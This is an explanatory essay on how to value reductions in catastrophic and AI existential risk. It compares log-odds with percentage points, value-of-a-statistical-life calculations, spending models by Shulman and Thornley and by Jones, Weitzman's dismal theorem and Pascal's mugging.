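A farmer whose £200,000 barn has a 1% chance of burning down this year has an expected loss of £2,000. At 0.1% the expected loss would be £200, and at 0.01% it would be £20. Each tenfold fall in probability lowers the log-odds by about 3.3 bits, but the first cuts the expected loss by £1,800 and the second by only £180. To decide how much to pay for sprinklers, the farmer needs to know how many percentage points they would take off the chance of the barn burning down.

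### What a bit is worth

The number of percentage points in a bit depends on the starting probability. If $\ell = \ln(p/(1-p))$ is the natural log-odds, then $d\ell/dp = 1/(p(1-p))$, so a small shift in the log-odds changes the probability by

$$\Delta p \approx p(1-p)\,\Delta\ell$$

Multiplying a log-odds shift in bits by 0.693 converts it to natural-log units. Lowering the log-odds by a tenth of a bit reduces a 20% risk by about 1.1 percentage points, but a 0.12% risk by only about 0.008 percentage points.

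A one-bit reduction in log-odds is too large for this approximation. It halves the odds, which lowers the probability $p$ by exactly $p(1-p)/(2-p)$. The last column of the table assumes that the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people.

| Risk before | Risk after halving the odds | Points removed | Expected deaths avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 0.06% | 0.06 | 4.8 million |
| 5% | 2.6% | 2.4 | 195 million |
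| 20% | 11.1% | 8.9 | 711 million |
| 50% | 33.3% | 16.7 | 1.3 billion |
| 99% | 98.0% | 1.0 | 78 million |

Halving the odds of catastrophe is worth most to someone who puts its probability at about 59%, because it lowers that probability by 17.2 percentage points. In the adversarial collaboration, it is worth 148 times as much to the concerned group, at 20%, as to the sceptics, at 0.12%. It lowers the probability by about one percentage point for someone at either 99% or 2%.

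### Valuing actions by the log-odds of survival

People who are nearly certain of doom can find this discouraging, because even excellent work removes very little risk. Yudkowsky wrote "Death with Dignity" in response to that problem. He thought humanity's chance of survival was so low that doubling it would take it "from 0% to 0%", and suggested that people aim to help humanity die with more dignity, measured in log-odds of survival. A project that doubled the odds would earn one bit of dignity however low they were. The essay came out on 1 April 2022, and Speyer was unsure how seriously to take it in *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, a speech about the essay and AI risk.

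The proposal was also meant to discourage desperate schemes. Someone who expects to die anyway may assume whatever would make their plan work. Making three such assumptions, each with a 10% chance of being true, means planning for one possible world in a thousand. Yudkowsky thought that people who do this lose touch with the world they actually live in, and often do harm.

*Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts the goal of maximising the log-odds but finds talk of dying with dignity demotivating. In card games, a losing player's "outs" are the cards that could still win the game.

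For a single choice with known results, maximising the log-odds of survival leads to the same decision as maximising the probability, because one always rises with the other. An action that gives a 2% chance of survival beats one that gives 1.5% on either measure. Log-odds become useful when success depends on many contributions and nobody knows how much is needed.

Suppose the chance of survival follows an S-shaped curve as safety research improves, staying near zero at first, then rising steeply and flattening out near 100%. Optimists think humanity is already on the steep part, and pessimists think it is far below. Suppose also that one project would add 0.2 bits and another 0.1. Someone who puts the risk of doom at 20% values either project about 16 times as highly as someone who puts it at 99%, but both value the first project about twice as highly as the second. They can therefore agree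 on which project to fund first without agreeing on where the steep part begins. Christiano's example of a research breakthrough relied on the same property.

Log-odds also help people see the value of early contributions. If survival has a 0.1% chance and ten projects each double the odds, the first adds 0.1 percentage points and the tenth adds 16.7, bringing the chance of survival to 50.6%. Someone who considered each project alone might dismiss all ten. But someone who puts survival at 0.1% can't consistently expect all ten projects to succeed, because that estimate allows at most a 0.2% chance that the probability of survival will ever reach 50%.

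### Where the log-odds goal goes wrong

Trying to maximise average log-odds can lead to worse choices when the result of an action is uncertain. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay gave an example, which works out as follows:

| Policy | Chance of survival | Average log-odds (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Certain result | 0.5% | −7.64 |
| Even chance of 0.1% or 1% | 0.55% | −8.30 |

The uncertain policy gives humanity a better chance, but the certain one has higher average log-odds. Someone who chose policies by their average log-odds would also avoid useful information. Before they learn how the uncertain policy turned out, humanity's chance is 0.55%, or −7.50 bits in log-odds, and finding out lowers the log-odds by 0.8 bits on average.

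One reply compared log-odds to a gambler's bankroll. A gambler who expects many more bets shouldn't risk everything on a 51% chance of doubling their money, even though the bet is favourable. Similarly, seeking steady gains in log-odds may be a good habit in the short run, as long as the final goal is to raise the probability of survival.

Bits are a bad guide to dividing money between separate risks. Ord estimates the natural risk of existential catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 per century. Halving the odds of a natural catastrophe and halving the odds of a 20% AI risk are both one-bit reductions, but the first lowers the probability by 0.005 percentage points and the second by 8.9. A foundation that paid the same amount per bit would spend equally on each, although the first would bring about 1/1,800 of the benefit.

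The mistake comes from measuring each risk on its own scale. Yudkowsky proposed using humanity's overall log-odds of survival. On that measure, halving the odds of an AI catastrophe adds about one bit, while halving the odds of a natural catastrophe adds about 0.0004 bits.

### The value of a statistical life

Governments often have to compare a reduced risk of death with a cost in money. They use the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is based on what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,420 to lower their risk of death by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death, and that total is the VSL. It doesn't mean that anyone would accept $14.2 million in exchange for certain death.

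The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives this figure for analyses based on 2025 prices. The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million, and the department increases it as prices and incomes rise.

Researchers can estimate the value of a statistical life by asking people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death, or by observing the choices they make. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* gives examples of the second method, which can use spending on bike helmets and smoke alarms or the extra pay for dangerous jobs. American agencies mostly use wage data, while European agencies tend to use surveys.

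In January 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviewed its emission limits for gas turbines and stopped putting a dollar value on the illness and deaths avoided. It said such figures had conveyed more certainty than was warranted, and that it would still count the reductions in emissions. *Cost Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the fierce criticism that followed, including a New York Times headline that the agency had valued human life at "Zero Dollars". When an analysis gives costs in dollars and benefits in tonnes of pollution, readers have to weigh the two themselves and can easily overlook the benefits.

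### The same measure at 0.12% and at 20%

If an existential catastrophe would kill all 330 million Americans, the loss in American lives alone would be about $4,700 trillion, at $14.2 million per life. Reducing the risk by one percentage point is therefore worth $47 trillion. Halving the odds is worth $2.8 trillion to someone who puts the risk at 0.12% and $417 trillion to someone who puts it at 20%.

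The second figure is about 15 years of US GDP, or $1.26 million per American, which very few could pay. The VSL is based on small risks, and people who would pay $1,420 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death can't pay 889 times as much to avoid an 8.9% chance. At 20%, then, the calculation justifies a very large effort but can't be used to set a budget.

A better test is a smaller measure, such as a US government programme of AI safety research and regulation costing $400 billion. To be worth the money, the programme would have to reduce the risk by 0.0085 percentage points, which is 7% of the sceptics' estimate and 0.04% of the concerned group's.

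This counts a death in 2090 as equal to a death today. Cost-benefit analysis normally discounts the future, so a benefit counts for less the later it comes. Shulman and Thornley report that the White House office that reviews regulations has told agencies to use annual discount rates of 3% and 7%. The next table shows how much of the risk the programme must remove if the government pays for it now and the benefit arrives later. Thirty-seven years is halfway from the end of 2026 to the end of 2100.

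| Discounting | Points needed | Share of 0.12% | Share of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0085 | 7% | 0.04% |
| 3% a year for 37 years | 0.025 | 21% | 0.13% |
| 7% a year for 37 years | 0.10 | 87% | 0.5% |
| 7% a year for 74 years | 1.28 | impossible | 6.4% |

So a sceptic and a concerned expert could both support the programme if they thought it would remove a quarter of the risk and discounted at 3%, but they would disagree if they discounted at 7%. They would also disagree about a $5 trillion programme, because even at 3% it would have to reduce the risk by more than 0.12 percentage points to justify its cost, and the sceptic's estimate of the total risk is only 0.12%.

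The comparison assumes that the programme removes the same share of the risk whoever is right. A sceptic may doubt this too, because if the main danger is something nobody has thought of, money spent on the dangers people talk about might reduce the risk very little.

### A programme against several catastrophes

Shulman and Thornley apply the same method to nuclear wars, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Ord's estimates for the next hundred years are 5% for full-scale nuclear war, 3% for engineered pandemics and 10% for AI, which combine to about 17%, or 1.85% per decade. Shulman and Thornley calculate that an American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

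They then list measures that the US government could take, such as developing vaccines and protective equipment, monitoring wastewater for new diseases, strengthening arms control and funding AI safety research. They put the cost at less than $400 billion over ten years, with AI taking up to $10 billion. Their calculation goes as follows:

1. The measures reduce the risk of a global catastrophe over the decade by 0.1 percentage points.
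2. At least 5 in 9 people would die in such a catastrophe, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points.
3. With 330 million Americans, that prevents 181,500 expected deaths.
4. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, this is worth $1.27 trillion.
5. Discounting at 7% for ten years leaves $646 billion.

About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, so the programme is worth its cost even if future generations are given no weight. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the reduction. With that figure, a 3% discount rate and the department's main value of a statistical life for 2021, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

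The estimate of 0.1 percentage points in the first step is the weakest part of the argument. Its defence is to imagine a large set of worlds that could be ours for all we know, and to claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This restates the estimate without giving evidence for it. The result leaves some room for error, since the programme would break even at 0.062 points.

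The AI sceptics could accept much of this. Their 0.12% by 2100 is about 0.016% per decade if the risk is constant, so for them nearly all the benefit would have to come from preventing wars and pandemics. But the AI measures cost only $10 billion. At the same value per percentage point, they would break even if they cut the risk by 0.0015 points, about a tenth of the sceptics' risk for the decade.

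Shulman and Thornley also give an argument about pandemics that doesn't require estimating the probability of an unprecedented event. Pandemics as bad as COVID-19 happen about once a century, and one estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Cutting the yearly chance of another from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures on their list would cost.

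### How much of the economy to spend

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, asks what share of US gross domestic product (GDP) should go towards preventing an AI catastrophe. The paper's starting calculation values a statistical life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the GDP per person of about $85,000. During the COVID-19 pandemic, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP by reducing economic activity.

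Willingness to pay isn't the same as the right amount to spend, because the money might not work. In Jones's model, people spend a share $x$ of GDP each year for ten years and then face a single risk of extinction:

$$\delta(x) = (1-\varphi)\,\delta_0 + \varphi\,\delta_0\,e^{-\alpha x}$$

Here $\delta_0$ is the risk with no spending, $\varphi$ is the share of it that money can remove and $\alpha$ measures how well the spending works. The main version of the model assumes:

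- a 1% risk with no spending
- half of the risk can be removed
- spending one full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part
- the rest of an average American's life is worth 180 years of consumption
- future generations have no value

These assumptions make $\alpha$ about 6.9. People should keep spending until another dollar would do them as much good if they consumed it, which happens when

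$$e^{\alpha x} = \alpha\,\varphi\,\delta_0\,V\,(1-x)^2$$

$V$, the value of the life people would have left after ten years, is about 122 years of consumption after discounting. The last term appears because money becomes more valuable to people as they give up more of it. With a 1% risk, the two sides are equal at $x$ = 0.158, so the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

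The table shows how the answer changes with the risk. The top and bottom rows apply Jones's equation to the estimates from the adversarial collaboration, converted to a constant risk per decade.

| Risk over ten years with no spending | Best spending per year, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| 0.016% (sceptics) | 0% |
| 0.5% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 15.8% |
| 2% | 23.2% |
| 3.0% (concerned group) | 27% |

Each doubling of the risk between 0.5% and 2% adds about 7.5% of GDP to the best level of spending. The benefit of removing a given share of the risk is proportional to the probability, but the best amount to spend rises roughly with its logarithm, because each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before. Below a risk of about 0.24%, the best amount to spend in the model is zero, because even the first dollar would do more good if people kept it.

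Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. When the risk could be anything from 0% to 2%, recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in a third of the simulations. When the risk could be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, and recommended spending was zero in only 13% of the simulations. In the main version, giving some weight to one future generation as large as the present one raised recommended spending from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP.

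The result that sceptics should spend nothing seems to conflict with Shulman and Thornley's, but most of the difference comes from assumptions about how much spending reduces the risk. Shulman and Thornley expect $400 billion, about 1.4% of one year's GDP, to lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points from 1.85%, a reduction of about 5%. In Jones's model, the same spending would reduce the risk by about 0.5%. Nobody has measured either figure. If the first few billion dollars of AI safety research are unusually effective, as early work on a neglected problem may be, even someone with a very low estimate of the risk should want to spend them.

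### The cost of delay

Some policies have drawbacks besides the money they cost. A pause in AI development, for example, would delay whatever good AI would do, such as curing diseases. In an earlier paper, *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) considered a scenario in which AI would raise economic growth to 10% a year but carried a one-time risk of killing everyone. Jones reports that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI also makes people live longer.

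By a rough calculation, whether delaying advanced AI would save lives depends on how large the extinction risk is. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population. Suppose, as an extreme case, that advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths as soon as it arrived. A one-year delay would then lead to as many deaths, on average, as a 0.75-point increase in the risk of extinction. If someone puts that risk at 20%, the delay saves lives overall if it removes more than about 4% of that risk. At an estimate of 0.12%, even removing all of the risk would not make up for the deaths during the delay.

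If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the delay needs to reduce the risk by only 0.075 percentage points, which is still more than 60% of the risk the sceptics estimate. The calculation counts every death equally, although most people who die in a given year are old and most people killed by extinction would not be. It also ignores everyone who would never be born after an extinction. Both simplifications make delay look worse than it is. But if AI could greatly extend life, each person who died during the delay would lose far more than a few years.

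So the format of an estimate matters less here than whether people state the benefits in the same terms as the risks. No one can yet compare "a 5% risk of extinction" with "a cure for cancer ten years sooner".

### The dismal theorem

All of these calculations assume that the expected loss is finite. Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, argued in his "dismal theorem" that the expected loss from climate change might be infinite.

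A 10% chance of a $1 trillion loss adds $100 billion to the expected loss. If each tenfold larger loss is 100 times less likely, the next two add $10 billion and $1 billion, and the total never exceeds about $111 billion. But if each tenfold larger loss is only 5 times less likely, the next two add $200 billion and $400 billion, and the total grows without limit. Statisticians call the second distribution "fat-tailed". Weitzman (2011) describes this as a race between falling probabilities and rising damages.

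*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2008) explains where fat tails can come from. Scientists have to estimate how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases from limited data, which can't put narrow bounds on the damage. Even after they learn from the evidence, they remain uncertain about the model, and that uncertainty makes extreme outcomes more likely than the model alone would suggest.

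The theorem also depends on how much an extra dollar is worth to the very poor. In many economic models, including Jones's, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved, and 10,000 times as much to someone whose consumption has fallen by 99%. Its value grows without limit as consumption approaches zero, so people would give up almost everything today to secure a little more in the very worst case, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis gives no usable answer.

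In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), climate economist William Nordhaus agreed that the choice of probability distribution is important but found that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which exclude a wide range of uncertain situations. Economists later tested the theorem on estimates from three climate models, and two of the three did not support it. In his 2011 reply, Weitzman emphasized the basic ideas much more than the technical details.

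The theorem has less force for extinction if each life has a finite value. The most the United States can lose is then about $4,700 trillion, and a 1 in a billion chance of losing it is an expected loss of $4.7 million. The expected loss can still be hard to estimate, because it is proportional to a probability nobody can check, but it can't be infinite unless the loss includes an unlimited number of future people.

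### Tiny probabilities of enormous stakes

Shulman and Thornley avoid counting future people because they say that doing so would justify extreme sacrifices for minuscule reductions in risk, and that a democratic government that acted on this argument would lose most of its support. For example, if extinction would prevent 10 trillion future lives and a government valued each at $14.2 million, reducing the risk by 1 in a billion would be worth $142 billion. One objection is that many moral views, including ones that don't depend on the number of future people, treat the end of humanity as especially bad and worth great effort to avoid.

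Philosophers call the extreme version of the problem "Pascal's mugging". A stranger demands five dollars and threatens unimaginable harm if you refuse. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but if the threatened harm is large enough, multiplying it by the tiny chance that the threat is real gives an expected loss of more than five dollars. Most people think paying would be absurd.

Speyer calls it a strawman when critics say, as they sometimes do, that worrying about AI is the same mistake, and points out that precautions can be sensible even when the probability is very low. Wearing a seat belt is worthwhile even though the chance of a serious crash on a short car journey is, by Speyer's figure, around 1 in 100 million. Even the sceptics' estimate for AI, 1 in 62,000 a year, is about 1,600 times as high as that single-journey risk.

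Ignoring every probability below some cut-off would justify refusing the mugger, but decisions would then depend on how a risk is divided up. A driver who ignored all risks below 1 in a million would never wear a seat belt, because the risk on each trip is below the cut-off, even though the risk over a lifetime of driving is above it.

Whether an action resembles Pascal's mugging depends on how much it changes the probability of catastrophe. A government programme that lowers that probability by 0.1 percentage points has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, which is far higher than the probability in a mugging. One person's small donation might have a 1 in 10 billion chance. That case is harder to distinguish from a mugging, though many such donations together could achieve as much as the government programme.

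Speyer's title refers to a problem for pessimists. If the chance of survival is so low that people need logarithms to keep track of it, then giving up everything for a wonderful future means betting on a tiny probability of an enormous gain, which is the mugging in reverse. Speyer doubts that the odds are that bad, because so much about AI is unknown.

### Several catastrophes at once

A country that faces many possible catastrophes can't judge each policy separately. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that society should not necessarily avert every catastrophe, even if the benefit of averting each one exceeds the cost.

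Suppose there are eight catastrophes, and averting each is worth 20% of GDP and costs 15%. Each policy passes a cost-benefit test on its own, but together they cost 120% of GDP. Well before spending reached that level, people would be so poor that paying for the next policy would hurt them more than the danger it removed.

The value of preventing one catastrophe that would kill everyone depends on the risk of others. If two such risks are independent and each is 50%, the chance of surviving both is 25%. Removing one risk raises that chance by 25 points, to 50%, and then removing the other raises it by 50 points, to 100%. A policy that removes one risk is therefore worth more if the government also removes the other. The effect is negligible when the risks are small. With two 1% risks, removing the first adds 0.99 points and then removing the second adds 1.

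A government that spent Jones's 15.8% of GDP on reducing AI risk would have less left for preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Before adopting that figure as a target, it should compare how many percentage points of risk a dollar removes in each case.

### What people say they would pay

A VSL based on surveys makes sense only if people would pay more for a larger reduction in risk. For small risks, the amount they would pay should be nearly proportional to the reduction. Someone who would pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death should pay close to $200 to avoid a 2 in 100,000 chance, since neither payment makes them much poorer.

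Surveys often find that the amount people would pay to reduce a risk hardly depends on the size of the reduction. If someone would pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, and also $100 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance, the first answer implies a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million and the second implies $1 million. James Hammitt and John Graham reviewed the existing surveys and found that most were poorly designed to detect this problem. When they repeated a recent survey that had reported plausible results, they found that it had the same problem to a severe degree.

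With Phaedra Corso, they then tested whether pictures would help. Corso, Hammitt and Graham (2001) asked separate groups of people what they would pay for different reductions in the risk of death. Some saw one of three pictures and others saw none:

| Visual aid | Did people pay more for a larger reduction? | Was the payment consistent with proportionality? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Linear scale | Yes | No |
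| Logarithmic scale | Yes | Yes |
| 25,000 dots | Yes | Yes |

The dots let people see a small number as part of a large population, much like the icon arrays used in medicine. The logarithmic scale's success is more surprising, because people read logarithmic graphs of COVID-19 deaths badly. On such a scale, a cut from 4 to 2 in 10,000 looks the same size as a cut from 2 to 1, although it saves twice as many lives. The scale may have helped because it made small risks visible and easy to tell apart, whereas a linear scale squeezes them together at the bottom.

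A logarithmic chart might not work as well for AI, because it would show a fall from 20% to 10% and a fall from 0.12% to 0.06% as equally large. A reader who judged by distance would value them equally, though the first is worth about 167 times as much. A picture with 25,000 dots would show 2,500 fewer coloured dots in the first case and 15 fewer in the second.

### Format and support for AI policy

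The way a writer states the risk could therefore affect which policies the public supports, but experiments on other subjects have had mixed results. In the charity experiment described earlier, people gave more when the fall in a death rate was written as "1 in X". In the Canadian experiment on COVID-19 graphs, changing the scale made no difference to support for confinement.

An experiment on AI risk would need to vary both the format and the probability. Researchers could tell some people that the risk of extinction is 20% and others that it is 0.12%, giving half of each group the percentage and the other half "1 in 5" or "1 in 833". They could then ask everyone whether they would support a specific measure, such as a safety programme that costs each household $500 a year and halves the risk.

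If "1 in X" raised support equally at both probabilities, it would only have made people more alarmed. A format that helps people decide should widen the difference in support between 20% and 0.12%, since the measure does far more good at 20%. Researchers could also vary the cost. At $5 a year, people might reasonably support the measure at either probability, so a format that didn't change their answers would have done no harm.
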